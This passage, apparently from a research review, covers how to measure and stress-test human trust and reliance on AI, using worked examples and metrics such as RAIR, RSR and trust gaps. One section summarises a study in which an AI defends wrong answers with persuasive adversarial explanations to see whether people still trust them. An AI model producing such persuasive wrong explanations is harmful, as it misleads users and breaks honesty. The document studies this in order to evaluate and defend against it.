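A single mistake is evidence about how trustworthy an AI was all along, so some loss of trust is reasonable, even though the mistake doesn't mean the AI has become less trustworthy. How much loss is reasonable depends on what the person has already seen.

Suppose a radiologist initially considers every possible accuracy rate for her software equally likely. If all of its first 99 suggestions are correct, her best estimate of its accuracy is about 99% (100/101), and one error lowers this to about 98% (100/102). If she has seen only four suggestions, all correct, her estimate is about 83% (5/6), and one error lowers it to about 71% (5/7). The same error therefore justifies a drop of about one percentage point after 99 correct suggestions and about 12 after four.

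People often react more strongly. *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes users who reject otherwise accurate systems after seeing them fail once. The construction review cites research in which failures affected trust more than successes did. This asymmetry is partly justified, since a hundredth correct suggestion would have raised the radiologist's estimate by only about a hundredth of a point. But a single failure wouldn't justify giving up on software with such a good record.

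The calculation assumes that the software's accuracy is constant and that all errors are equally informative. If the software missed an obvious tumour the day after the hospital installed a new scanner, she would have good reason to suspect a lasting problem and lower her trust much further.

If the software is as good as before, most of her trust should persist, so trust repair and calibration have the same goal in this case. The method of repair still matters. Telling her how uncertain a suggestion is could help her predict the next error. An apology without that information is an irrelevant disturbance, so it shouldn't restore her trust.

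### Workload that makes checking costly

Accepting an AI's output unchecked under pressure can be sensible, even if it looks like over-trust. Consider an accounts clerk who checks invoices that an AI has filled in. Checking is worthwhile if:

chance of an error × chance that checking catches it × cost of missing it > cost of checking

Suppose the AI makes errors on 5% of invoices, the clerk catches half of them when she checks, and an error that she misses takes 60 minutes to correct later. A check then saves her 1.5 minutes on average (0.05 × 0.5 × 60). If it takes one minute, she should check. At the end of the month, a one-minute check also delays other work, and the total time lost might be three minutes. She should then accept the invoices unchecked, even though her opinion of the AI hasn't changed.

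Irrelevant disturbances therefore shouldn't change her trust, but her reliance can rise with her workload. Her reliance should still respond to the AI's performance. If the AI's error rate rose to 20%, a check would save six minutes, so she should resume checking however busy she was. An evaluator can test this by raising the workload with both a good and a degraded AI and asking about trust separately in each condition.

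People who stop checking also stop finding errors. A clerk who accepted every invoice in a busy week might not learn that the AI was making more errors until the corrections began to arrive. Skipping the checks would have been reasonable given what she knew, but it would also have made her trust slower to adjust. Checking a small random sample would take little time and give her some protection.

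### Stress that affects both the person and the AI

Some stressors make the task harder for both the person and the software. If a fault in a scanner blurs the images, the software's accuracy might fall from 90% to 70% while the radiologist's accuracy without it falls from 85% to 55%. She should now trust the software less. But if she can't tell which of its suggestions are wrong, she should follow it more often when its answer differs from hers, because her own accuracy has fallen further. An evaluator who expected her reliance to fall along with the software's accuracy would wrongly mark the increase as a failure. The evaluator therefore needs to know how accurate she is alone on the same blurred images.

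The team may still have low functional resilience, because well-calibrated trust helps little when she and the software make mistakes on the same images. The best decision may be to repeat the scan, so a test that only lets participants accept or reject the AI's answer could underestimate how well they would cope in practice.

### Choosing a meaning

Trust robustness does not appear to have a standard definition. The European guidelines concern the robustness of AI systems, not of people's trust in them. *Trust in AI* (2024), a review, uses the term for mathematical models of trust that allow for attackers or for advisers who hide what they have observed.

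Evaluators should therefore state which meaning they are using before they collect any data. Otherwise, a developer could report that users had retained 97.5% of their trust when the AI was wrong, and readers might take this for good news. The right choice depends on what the evaluator wants to find out:

| Evaluator's purpose | Meaning to use | Good result |
|---|---|---|
| Check that users don't abandon a sound AI after a rare error or an irrelevant disturbance | Trust persistence | Trust stays close to its earlier level while the AI's performance is unchanged |
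| Find out whether users notice when the AI deteriorates or misleads them | Calibration robustness | Trust falls when the AI gets worse and otherwise stays about the same |
| Find out whether the work still gets done when the AI fails | Functional resilience | Task performance stays close to its earlier level or returns to it |
| Decide whether the AI is suitable for a new site or new kinds of data | Robustness of the AI | The AI performs acceptably on data unlike its training data |

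## Measuring trust and scoring reliance

Ratings of trust alone are enough to measure only one of the four meanings of trust robustness, trust persistence, yet most researchers collect nothing else. *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems*, a review of 33 studies, found that 24 measured trust only by asking participants about it. Seven combined these self-reports with another method, usually behaviour, and two used behaviour alone. A study that collects only ratings can show that trust persisted, but not whether people followed the right advice.

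### Questionnaires

Questionnaires, such as the commonly used Trust in Automation Scale, measure trust as an attitude. In *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, participants read a description of an AI system and rated 12 items about it from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Their trust score was the average rating. Answers were highly consistent across items (Cronbach's alpha was 0.94, where 1 is perfect consistency). That alone doesn't show that the items measure trust, since they would also be consistent if they all measured how much people liked the system.

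Twelve questions take too long to ask repeatedly, so researchers often give a questionnaire only before and after a task. The same paper offers a three-item version for more frequent use. It also measures people's general tendency to trust machines on a separate scale. Evaluators should keep the two measures separate, because a general tendency is a poor guide to how someone's view of a particular AI changes when that AI starts to fail.

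Some questionnaires also ask about self-confidence. In *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, an experiment on matching photographs of faces, participants rated their trust in the algorithm and their confidence in their own ability from 0 to 10. The main measure was "relative trust", or trust minus self-confidence. Relative trust helps to explain reliance, because people have more reason to follow advice when they doubt themselves, but it can be misleading under stress. Suppose blurred photographs lower a participant's trust from 8 to 6 and her self-confidence from 6 to 3. Her relative trust rises from 2 to 3, although she trusts the algorithm less. An evaluator measuring trust persistence should therefore report the two ratings separately.

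Self-reports have other weaknesses. Ficke, Carmody and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Measurement of Trust Dynamics in Human-Agent Teams*, cite social desirability, where people may give the answer that seems most acceptable. *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation* notes that many questionnaires mix questions about attitudes with questions about intentions. Under a heavy workload, someone might intend to use an AI more without thinking any better of it, and a mixed questionnaire would record this as a rise in trust.

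Scores from different questionnaires are not interchangeable either. *Multilevel confirmatory factor analysis reveals two distinct human–automation trust constructs* (Yamani, Long and colleagues, 2024) compared two trust scales and concluded that they measured different things. Researchers also often rewrite a scale's items to suit their experiment. According to *Exploratory Models of Human-AI Teams* (2024), many experiments on human-AI teams modify the items so heavily that they no longer measure trust as the original scale defined it. *Systematic Review of the Use and Modification* (2025), a review of one widely used trust scale, also warns that altering a validated survey can easily undermine it. The safest course is to use one scale in its original wording throughout the test.

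A questionnaire for a stress test also has to be sensitive enough to detect a change in trust. *Sensitivity of Trust Scales in the Face of Errors* compared two validated questionnaires with a single question in a COVID-19 triage scenario and found all three equally sensitive. A single question may therefore be enough when evaluators can't interrupt a task for long, although this finding comes from one scenario. *Sensitivity of Self-Report Measures of Trust in Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2025) examines sensitivity in teams that include autonomous agents. Existing surveys may not capture how trust changes in these teams because researchers developed them for trust between people or trust in automation. Anyone using the paper's results should consult the *Corrigendum* (2025) in the same issue of the proceedings.

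Trust ratings sometimes barely change when the automation's reliability does. In *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, about 80 participants rated their trust from 0 to 100 while the automation became either more or less reliable. There was no significant sign that trust rose in one group and fell in the other (p = 0.74), as it would have if it had followed reliability. The participants may not have noticed the change, or they may have noticed it without adjusting their ratings. An evaluator can help separate these explanations by asking people to estimate how often the automation has recently been right.

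### Ratings during the task

Desai, Kaniarasu and colleagues (2013), in *Impact of robot failures and feedback on real-time trust*, argue that trust ratings made after a run mask changes in trust during it. They also warn that these ratings are subject to a primacy-recency effect, in which the beginning and end of an experience influence people's judgement more than the middle. If a robot fails halfway through a run and then works well until the end, a final rating may show little loss of trust.

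Researchers can track trust by asking a short question at regular intervals. In *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, participants completed 300 trials with automation whose reliability moved between 50% and 100% in steps of ten percentage points. Every ten trials, they rated their agreement with the statement "I can trust the automated system" by marking a line running from "disagree" to "agree". Each person gave 30 ratings, five at each level of reliability, so the researchers could see how quickly trust responded to each change in reliability.

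Another solution is a slider that people can move whenever they like. *Anytime Trust Rating Dynamics in a Human-Robot Interaction Task* (2024) used one with participants who commanded a robot arm to sort cargo on a simulated International Space Station. A slider interrupts people less than a prompt does, but when someone doesn't move it, it is hard to tell whether their trust is unchanged or they are too busy. Being too busy is more likely under time pressure, so prompts at fixed moments are probably better for a test that raises workload.

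Asking people often how much they trust an AI could make them more careful. Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, checked this by having some participants answer science questions with an AI's help without rating their trust. Participants who gave ratings made the right final decision in 61.9% of cases, compared with 60.2% for those who didn't, and the two groups relied on the AI to a similar degree. This suggests that one quick rating per question has little effect, but the result may not apply to longer questionnaires or more absorbing tasks.

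The timing of a failure matters too. *Effects of changing reliability on trust of robot systems* (Desai, Medvedev and colleagues, 2012) describes an earlier experiment in which participants handled a robot through difficult scenarios that required them to use its autonomous mode. The robot became less reliable at different points in different scenarios. These drops affected people's trust, how often and when they switched the robot's mode, and how well they thought they had performed. Participants also tied their trust more closely to their own actions than to the robot's performance. When trust falls after a failure, the person may be reacting partly to how they handled the robot, so an evaluator shouldn't assume that they have judged the robot accurately.

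An evaluator can summarise ratings from a whole run with the area under the trust curve, which adds up trust over time. Suppose a run lasts ten minutes and the robot works well except in the fifth and sixth minutes. One operator's trust is 80 while the robot works and 20 while it fails. The area under her curve is 680 (8 × 80 + 2 × 20), or an average of 68. Another operator's trust stays at 68 throughout, so he has the same area, even though only the first reacted to the failure.

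The area therefore measures how much trust people kept overall, which makes it suitable for studying trust persistence. It can measure calibration only if the evaluator compares trust with the robot's performance at each moment. If we could put the robot's reliability on the same scale, at 80 for eight minutes and then 20 for two, the first operator's trust would match it throughout. The second operator's trust would be 12 points too low for the first eight minutes and 48 points too high for the last two, an average error of 19.2 points. Researchers study how quickly trust falls and returns separately, using models of trust over time.

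### Comparing ratings with performance

To turn trust ratings into a calibration score, researchers must decide how much trust each output deserves. *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), a study of large language model agents as daily assistants, uses a simple rule. Participants answered yes or no to whether they trusted the agent's plan for a task, and the researchers had graded each plan. A participant's trust counted as calibrated if they trusted a plan with the top grade of 5 or distrusted a plan with any lower grade.

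The measure is easy to use and scores each plan, but the average of those scores has the same weakness as team accuracy. Someone who trusts every plan will look well calibrated until the agent deteriorates, so an evaluator should score good and bad plans separately. The cut-off also matters, because trusting a plan with one small flaw counts as much against a person's calibration as trusting a useless one.

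### Behaviour

Behavioural measures record what people do with the AI, and software can log this at every decision without interrupting anyone. The simplest measure is whether people accept the AI's advice. Others are whether they check it, such as by opening the source of an answer or repeating a calculation, and whether they take over by switching the automation off or overriding it. *From Trust in Automation to Trust in AI in Healthcare*, a review of 30 years of research, also lists how long people take to respond. A quick acceptance may mean that someone didn't examine the advice, or that the case was easy.

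These measures often agree with ratings. Hartzler, a defence researcher, reports that in an experiment with a new way of rating trust in real time, behaviours that suggest high trust were more common when people rated their trust as high. But this is a tendency across many decisions, and a single acceptance is much harder to interpret because, as *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation* points out, people with very different opinions of the AI may make the same choice.

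The evidence so far suggests that a program cannot reliably infer trust from a log of the interaction. Srinivasan and Thomason tried five methods, based on information such as the AI's stated confidence and whether it had recently been right. They developed the methods on 45 sessions and tested them on another 30. The best method's estimates correlated at only 0.51 with the trust people reported, and none of the methods was good at detecting moments of very low or very high trust.

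An evaluator can get closer to people's beliefs by having them bet. For example, participants might stake two dollars on either a robot's success or a coin toss. Those who pick the robot presumably think it will succeed more than half the time. By repeating the choice with different odds, the evaluator could estimate the success rate they expect and compare it directly with the robot's actual rate. This avoids having to compare a trust rating with a percentage. However, the bets measure only how reliable people think the robot is, which is narrower than trust.

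### Physiological signals

Sensors can record heart rate, breathing, pupil size or the brain's electrical activity many times a second, which makes them attractive for jobs in which people can't stop to answer questions. *Modeling trust and its dynamics from physiological signals and embedded measures* considers operators who supervise an autonomous system remotely, for instance in space missions or search and rescue, and step in only at critical moments. They may do nothing visible for long periods, so there is little behaviour to measure.

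None of these signals is specific to trust. A racing heart may mean that an operator doubts the system, is working hard, or is frightened. This is a serious problem in stress tests because time pressure and workload can change the signals directly. As with ratings, an evaluator would need to compare a good AI with a degraded one under the same stressor.

Researchers also need ratings to learn what the signals mean. In *An EEG-network-metric based approach to real-time trust inference in human-autonomy teaming*, participants reported changes in their trust while electrodes on the scalp recorded their brain activity (EEG). Without these self-reports, the researchers could not have told whether a signal reflected a level of trust or some other thought or event. They built a separate model for each person and do not claim that trust levels are comparable between people. Such a model could show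 that an operator's trust had fallen since the start of a session, but not that she trusted the system less than her colleague did. If her self-reports were biased, the model would probably learn the bias.

### Recording the first judgement

To find out whether people rely on an AI appropriately, an evaluator needs to know what they would have decided without it. The usual method has three steps:

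1. The person judges the case alone.
2. The AI gives its advice.
3. The person makes a final judgement, which may be the same as the first.

Raees and Papangelis searched for experiments that measured appropriate reliance objectively and selected 22 of 729 search results. Twenty of these used this kind of sequence. Four showed people the advice from the start, and some of those four also included an experiment that used the sequence.

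In a hypothetical example, a radiologist reads 100 scans and decides whether to recall each patient for further tests. Her first judgement is right on 65 scans and the AI is right on 82. They agree on 67 scans, and she never changes her mind when they agree. Of the 33 scans on which they disagree, the AI is right on 25 and she is right on eight. She switches to the AI's answer on 20 of the 25 scans where it is right, and keeps her own on four of the eight where it is wrong.

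Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is the share of cases in which a person switches to correct advice after an initial error. Relative self-reliance (RSR) is the share in which they keep a correct first judgement in the face of wrong advice:

RAIR = 20 ÷ 25 = 0.80

RSR = 4 ÷ 8 = 0.50

Both scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is better. Studies need to report them together, because each is easy to maximise alone. A radiologist who always switched to the AI's answer would have a RAIR of 1 and an RSR of 0, and one who never switched would have the reverse.

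If the radiologist switched at random 70% of the time, whatever the AI advised, her RAIR would be about 0.70 and her RSR about 0.30. The two scores would add up to about 1 at any switching rate. Hers add up to 1.30, which shows that she has some ability to tell good advice from bad, but that it is limited. Her RSR is also very imprecise because it is based on eight cases.

RAIR and RSR are useful in a stress test because neither falls automatically when the AI makes more mistakes. RAIR covers only cases where the advice was right, and RSR covers only cases where it was wrong. If the radiologist's RSR drops after the software is degraded, either she has become worse at resisting wrong advice or the software's new errors are harder to spot. Both scores help assess functional resilience and whether her behaviour reflects the difference between good and bad advice, but neither measures her trust.

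Having people answer before they see the advice also makes them think about the case, and Srinivasan and Thomason's participants had to wait ten seconds before they could enter their first answer. Many real tools show the advice immediately. Radiologists who see a suggestion before looking at the scan may follow wrong advice more often than this sequence would suggest. An evaluator who suspects this could have a second group work with the advice visible from the start and compare the groups' final accuracy.

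### Why agreement is not enough

The radiologist's final judgement matches the AI's advice on 91 of the 100 scans. That figure can't show whether she relies on it appropriately, because it doesn't depend on which advice she followed. The table compares her with two colleagues who have the same first judgements and the same AI, and who also switch 24 times:

| | Switches to right advice | Switches to wrong advice | Agreement with AI | RAIR | RSR | Team accuracy |
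|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Our radiologist | 20 | 4 | 91% | 0.80 | 0.50 | 81% |
| Less discerning colleague | 16 | 8 | 91% | 0.64 | 0.00 | 73% |
| More discerning colleague | 24 | 0 | 91% | 0.96 | 1.00 | 89% |

All three agree with the AI equally often, but their accuracy ranges from 73% to 89%. The less discerning colleague accepts every piece of wrong advice and does worse than if she had switched at random.

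Agreement also includes the 67 scans on which the radiologist and the AI reached the same answer independently, which need not reflect any reliance. If a stressor made the scans easier to read, agreement would probably rise even if she had stopped looking at the AI's advice.

### Three views of appropriate reliance

Raees and Papangelis found that researchers score the same decisions in three ways. Ten of the 22 studies used the traditional view, which identifies over-reliance and under-reliance from the AI's advice and the final decision, without considering what the person first thought. Another ten used the appropriateness view, which Schemmer and colleagues introduced in 2023. This view, the source of RAIR and RSR, counts only cases in which either the person or the AI was initially right and the other was wrong. The remaining two studies used the dominance view of Cabitza and colleagues,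 which classifies the AI's influence on people as beneficial or detrimental.

Applied to the radiologist's 100 scans, the three views give these labels:

| First judgement | AI's advice | Final judgement | Scans | Traditional | Appropriateness | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 57 | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial reliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 10 | Over-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental reliance |
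| Wrong | Right | Right | 20 | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 5 | Under-reliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 4 | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 4 | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance |

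The differences are large enough to change a conclusion. On the traditional view, the radiologist over-relied on 14 of the 18 pieces of wrong advice, or 78%. But in ten of those cases she had made the same mistake before she saw the AI's answer, so it is odd to attribute those mistakes to reliance. Srinivasan and Thomason count only wrong advice that differs from the person's first answer, which would give four out of eight, or 50%. The formula in the review's appendix divides the same four cases by all 33 disagreements, which gives 12%. A reader who sees only "over-reliance" in a report can't tell which rate the evaluator calculated, and a team could seem to improve just because someone changed the denominator.

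The appropriateness view is usually the most useful for a stress test because it isolates the cases in which the advice could have helped or harmed. But it leaves out the ten scans that both the radiologist and the AI got wrong. These matter for functional resilience, since a mistake harms patients no matter who made it first, so an evaluator should also report team accuracy.

The reviewed studies are limited as evidence about working teams. Twenty of the 22 used lay participants or crowd workers, and seven simulated the AI. Most treated each decision as a one-off, and the review identifies changes in reliance over time as a research gap.

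### What trust ratings reveal about reliance

Raees and Papangelis conclude that ratings of trust and confidence do not necessarily show whether people rely on an AI appropriately. Someone can report high trust in a system because it tends to agree with them. This is a good reason not to use a questionnaire in place of RAIR and RSR.

Srinivasan and Thomason's experiment with doctors seems to support the opposite conclusion. They recruited 20 doctors online, and each diagnosed 30 patients from written descriptions of symptoms, choosing from four conditions. A simulated AI then gave its own diagnosis and a confidence level. The AI was right 71% of the time, compared with 74% for the doctors working alone. After each case, the doctors learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. The analysis covers cases where a doctor's first diagnosis differed from the AI's, and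 relates the doctor's final decision to the trust they had reported just before.

When their trust was low, the doctors rejected 68% of correct diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise. When their trust was high, they accepted 26% of wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% when it was lower. Trust ratings therefore predicted the kind of mistake doctors were likely to make.

The two findings are compatible because, as trust rose, doctors became more willing to follow the AI's advice, whether it was correct or incorrect. A trust rating can help an evaluator predict how often someone will switch, but it doesn't show how well they choose when to switch. A doctor with high trust might have a high RAIR and a low RSR, and a doctor with low trust the reverse, even if both are equally good at spotting errors.

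The doctors' results also have weaknesses. At the reported accuracy rates, the doctors and the AI would have disagreed in roughly 45% of cases, which leaves only about 260 decisions to split by level of trust and by whether the AI was right. The analysis also pools decisions from different doctors, so those who generally distrusted the AI supply more of the low-trust cases. If these doctors also differed in other ways, such as skill, that could explain part of the pattern. Doctors in a real clinic also seldom find out straight away whether a diagnosis was correct.

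Still, trust ratings were useful for deciding when to intervene. In a further experiment, Srinivasan and Thomason gave some doctors an explanation supporting the AI's diagnosis only when their trust was below 5. This reduced under-reliance and improved their accuracy at those moments. Showing the explanation every time made doctors less accurate overall. The benefit of timing explanations by trust ratings suggests that the ratings contain some information about reliance.

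### Separating the rate of reliance from the ability to discriminate

RAIR and RSR show how often a person made each kind of mistake, but not how well anyone could have done with the same information. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) addresses this. It distinguishes two kinds of loss, one caused by following the AI at the wrong rate and the other by failing to tell its good advice from its bad advice.

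The method compares people with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information and makes the best use of it, and with a second ideal decision-maker who must also follow the AI exactly as often as the people did. The difference in performance between the two ideals is the loss from following the AI too often or too rarely. Any difference between the second ideal and the people is the loss from choosing poorly when to follow it.

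Suppose the radiologist's AI also displays its confidence. In the 33 disagreements, it shows high confidence in 23 cases and is right in 22 of them. It shows low confidence in the other ten and is right in three. The best strategy is to follow the AI when its confidence is high and ignore it otherwise, which gives the right answer in 29 cases (22 + 7). The radiologist gets 24 right, five fewer than the best strategy.

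She followed the AI 24 times, only once more than the ideal. At that rate, her best strategy would have been to follow all the high-confidence advice and one randomly chosen piece of low-confidence advice, which would have made her right in 28.6 cases on average (22 + 0.3 + 6.3). Following the AI once too often therefore explains only 0.4 of her five lost cases, and poor discrimination explains the other 4.6. She needs to learn to use the confidence display, since telling her to trust the AI more or less would hardly help.

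A colleague who never followed the AI would get only eight of the 33 cases right. That is the most anyone could get right without ever following it, so all 21 of his lost cases come from following it too rarely. He would do better by following it more often, even if he learned nothing about when it tends to fail.

In a stress test, the evaluator must recalculate the ideal for the degraded AI. If the AI became less accurate but its confidence display still worked, the ideal decision-maker would follow it less often, and a radiologist who kept her old habits would get more cases wrong by following it at the wrong rate. If the display also failed, even the ideal decision-maker would do worse, so errors the radiologist could not have detected would not count against her. The calculation requires knowing how often the AI is right at each level of confidence, which takes many more cases than the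 33 in this example.

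## Choosing and applying the stress

An evaluator can lower the accuracy of a radiologist's software by reversing 20 of its 100 suggestions at random. Some of these errors will be on scans she can read at a glance, so she'll probably catch them. A new scanner might instead cause the software to make 20 errors by missing faint calcifications in dense tissue, which are much harder to spot. She could pass the first test and fail the second, even though both involve the same number of errors.

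The best guide to a realistic stressor is a record of how the system, or one like it, has failed in use. The evaluator needs to know which cases it got wrong, how often, and whether its performance declined suddenly. If nobody has kept such a record, the people who use and maintain the system can usually describe how it has failed.

Matching the real frequency of errors is harder. If software is wrong on 2% of scans, a radiologist has to read 500 scans to encounter ten errors. Most experiments therefore make errors far more frequent than they would be at work, which may put participants on their guard. One compromise is to begin with a long run of good advice, so that people form normal expectations, and then introduce the errors close together. However, this measures how people respond to a sudden decline in the quality of advice, not to an occasional mistake.

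### Keeping the task constant

To attribute a change in trust to the stressor, the evaluator has to keep everything else the same. When the stressor is a drop in the AI's accuracy, it is better to keep the same cases and change the AI's advice than to use harder cases, which are usually harder for the person too.

An evaluator with 200 scans can split them into two sets that radiologists read equally well without help. Each participant then reads one set with the normal software and the other with the degraded version. Half the participants have the sets swapped, so every scan is read with both versions. If the normal software always comes first, the evaluator also needs a comparison group that uses the normal software throughout, because people may become tired or more skilled during the session.

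Afterwards, the evaluator should ask participants what they noticed, because a stressor that nobody noticed needs a different remedy from one that people noticed but ignored.

### Four kinds of stressor

Stressors change different things, so how a well-calibrated person should respond depends on the stressor. The table uses calibration robustness as its standard. If the standard were trust persistence, a fall in trust in the first row would count as a loss.

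| Stressor | What changes | Trust in the AI | Checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less reliable AI | How often the AI is right | Should fall as evidence of the decline builds up | Should increase |
| Persuasive errors | How convincing a wrong answer looks | Should not rise because of the wording, and should fall if the errors reveal a less reliable AI | Should increase where the person can't judge the answer directly |
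| Load or time pressure | How much attention and time the person has | Should stay the same | May reasonably decrease if it has become costly, but should still respond to errors |
| Altered information | What a message says, or seems to be based on, after passing through other people | Should stay the same, though trust in the message should fall if its origin is unclear | Should increase, starting with where the claim came from |

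This classification is a working tool rather than an established standard, and real incidents often combine several rows. A hospital that loses its main system may have to use a weaker one on its busiest day. An evaluator can reproduce that combination to see whether the work still gets done, but needs to test each stressor separately to learn which one caused a failure.

### When the AI becomes less reliable

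People can't adjust their trust to a decline they haven't noticed, and declines can be hard to notice. *Difficulties in Perceiving and Understanding Robot Reliability Changes* (2024) reports an experiment in which participants in virtual reality observed a simulated robot whose reliability changed. They judged its reliability before they had seen enough to be confident, and their behaviour departed from what the outcome probabilities would predict.

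Suppose a radiologist thinks it equally likely that her software is still right 90% of the time or has dropped to 70%, and she learns the correct answer after every scan. An error is three times as likely if the software has deteriorated (30% against 10%), so each error triples the odds that it has. Each correct suggestion multiplies those odds by about 0.78 (70 ÷ 90). If the software has deteriorated and she weighs every result this way, she will need about 19 scans on average to be 95% sure.

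For a drop from 90% to 85%, the same calculation gives about 240 scans. An evaluator who introduces a small decline and stops after 30 scans will probably find that trust hasn't changed, but even a perfectly rational observer's trust might not have changed much by then. The number of cases after the change should therefore depend on the size of the decline. In most workplaces, people would need longer still, because they start out thinking a decline is unlikely and get feedback late or not at all.

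The virtual-reality result suggests that people may instead reach a conclusion too soon. Under these assumptions, two errors in a row would make the radiologist 90% certain of a decline, but only about 32% certain if she had started out thinking there was a one-in-twenty chance of one. Someone who gives up on the software after two errors may turn out to be right, and would score well on a test that contains only real declines. The evaluator should include some sessions in which the software makes a few errors in a row by chance but has no lasting problem. Trust should dip only slightly in those sessions.

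To score the response, an evaluator can subtract the AI's trustworthiness from the person's trust. *CRiDiT* (2026), which describes a testbed for trust calibration, does this repeatedly during use:

Gap = estimated human trust − estimated machine trustworthiness

The testbed labels a person as over-trusting if the gap is above a chosen threshold, and as under-trusting if it is below the negative of that threshold. Suppose the threshold is 10 points on a 100-point scale. If the software's trustworthiness falls from 90 to 70 and the radiologist's trust falls from 85 to 82, her gap goes from −5 to +12, and she is now labeled over-trusting. With a threshold of 15, she would still count as calibrated. *CRiDiT* recommends a lower threshold where the risk is higher, and an evaluator should set it before seeing any data.

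The testbed also shows people both estimates and warns them when the gap crosses the threshold. These features may be good in a product, but they would spoil a test of whether people can notice a decline by themselves. If the real system will have such warnings, the evaluator can run the test with and without them.

### When wrong answers come with persuasive explanations

An AI can also mislead people without becoming less accurate, if its mistakes become more convincing. *When AI Persuades*, the security study by Fan and colleagues, is the most detailed recent attempt to measure this. Its 205 participants came from a US university and an online marketplace for paid tasks. Each participant saw 40 multiple-choice questions, each with an AI's answer and a few sentences of explanation. The answer was correct for ten questions and wrong for 30. Participants rated their trust from 1 to 7 after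 each question.

The study's main measure is the trust miscalibration gap:

Gap = average trust with adversarial explanations − average trust with benign explanations

Here, an "adversarial" explanation defends a wrong answer, and a "benign" one supports a correct answer. A gap of zero means that people trusted wrong answers as much as right ones. A discerning group would have a large negative gap because it would trust wrong answers much less. *CRiDiT*'s gap compares trust with trustworthiness, so it is not interchangeable with this one.

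Dividing the two averages instead of subtracting them gives a trust-retention ratio, the share of trust that survives when the answer is wrong:

Ratio = average trust with adversarial explanations ÷ average trust with benign explanations

Participants also said why they trusted or distrusted each answer. In about 65% of cases, they pointed to the explanation itself. In those cases, average trust was 4.53 for wrong answers and 4.59 for right ones, a gap of −0.06 and a ratio of 98.7%. The study bases its claim that trust was nearly identical on these figures.

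The claim is weaker for the whole sample. Across all ratings, the paper's tables imply average trust of about 4.43 for wrong answers and 4.81 for right ones, so the gap is −0.38 and the ratio 92%. Looking only at people who cited the explanation tends to make the gap smaller, because someone who recognised a wrong answer would be more likely to cite their own knowledge. Among ratings based on prior knowledge, average trust was 5.76 for right answers and 4.47 for wrong ones. Even so, a fall of 0.38 on a seven-point scale is small for a change from a right answer to a wrong one.

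The ratio alone can also mislead, so evaluators should report both averages with it. Participants who strongly distrusted AI at the start gave wrong answers an average trust rating of 3.65 and right answers 3.60, a ratio of 101%. Those who strongly trusted AI gave 4.61 and 5.78, a ratio of 80%. By the ratio alone, the sceptics were the most deceived, although they trusted the wrong answers least. This comparison illustrates the problem but is weak evidence about sceptics in general, because each of these groups seems to have contained only about five people.

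The results varied widely by subject. The gap ranged from −1.29 for politics and history to +0.51 for business and management, where participants trusted wrong answers more than right ones. Difficulty also made a large difference. The table gives average trust by difficulty, with some of the averages worked out from the paper's regression results:

| Difficulty of question | Wrong answers | Right answers | Gap | Ratio |
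|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 3.69 | 4.98 | −1.29 | 74% |
| Medium | 4.79 | 4.88 | −0.09 | 98% |
| High | 4.73 | 4.53 | +0.20 | 104% |

Participants clearly distinguished right answers from wrong ones on easy questions, but trusted the wrong answers slightly more on hard ones. GPT-4o rated the difficulty, so the categories may not match what people found hard. The pattern still makes sense, because someone who can't assess an answer can judge it only by its explanation. An evaluator who tests persuasive errors only on easy questions could therefore wrongly conclude that users are well protected.

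Participants showed little sign of learning from the easy questions that the AI was often wrong, which could still have protected them on the hard ones. A correct answer from the AI on the current question raised trust by 0.37 points, while a correct answer on the previous question raised it by only 0.01. Trust fell by only about 0.005 points per question, or 0.2 points over the whole session, even though three-quarters of the AI's answers were wrong.

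Fan and colleagues do report a steeper decline after what they call detected attacks, with average trust falling to nearly 2 after ten in a row. But they counted an attack as detected whenever a participant's trust rating was 3 or lower. People who give low ratings to everything will therefore tend to have the longest streaks, so the decline may partly reflect which participants are being averaged.

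The small carry-over in trust from one answer to the next suggests that an evaluator can mix right and wrong answers in a single session. This probably wouldn't hold if participants learned the correct answer each time, and it applies to trust in individual answers rather than in the AI as a whole.

In this design, the explanations for right and wrong answers followed the same template, so comparing the two kinds of answer mainly shows the effect of correctness. To isolate the effect of persuasion, an evaluator needs four conditions, with right and wrong answers each appearing with a plain and a persuasive explanation. The test is meant to detect whether persuasive wording does harm by narrowing the difference in trust between right and wrong answers. For example, if persuasive wording raised trust in right answers from 5.0 to 5.2 and in wrong answers from 3.5 to 4.5, the difference would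 fall from 1.5 points to 0.7.

The kind of error matters as well as its presentation. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) examines how people respond to flaws in an AI's written step-by-step reasoning. It counts a response as miscalibrated if the person misses the flaw and still reports high trust or agreement. When the AI's final verdict was wrong, responses were miscalibrated in 35% of cases where the reasoning left something out, 14% where it contradicted itself, and 12% where it included something invented. A test that used only contradictions would therefore underestimate how often people miss flaws and still trust or agree with the AI.

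When the verdict was right, the rate for omissions was even higher, at 42%. Those people had missed a flaw but were right to agree with the verdict. An evaluator therefore has to decide beforehand whether participants should judge the answer or the reasoning, and word the trust question accordingly.

### When people are busy or hurried

People who are short of time may reasonably check an AI less without trusting it more. The evaluator should base the time limit on how long checking takes. If people need eight seconds to check a suggestion, a five-second limit forces them to guess or comply, and the test doesn't measure their judgement. Unless the real job also leaves too little time to check, the limit should make checking difficult but possible.

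Baker, Hinton and colleagues (2026), in *The Timing Dependencies of Trust*, studied hurried decisions in virtual reality. They recruited 20 people and analysed data from 17. Participants watched the view from a simulated drone flying over dark countryside. When an object came into view, a marker appeared over it, and participants had 2.5 seconds to press a button for "target" or "non-target". The marker's colour showed how an AI assistant had classified the object.

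One version of the assistant responded immediately and was right 78% of the time. The other took roughly 0.9 to 1.6 seconds and was right 90% of the time. Participants' average accuracy depended heavily on whether the assistant was right:

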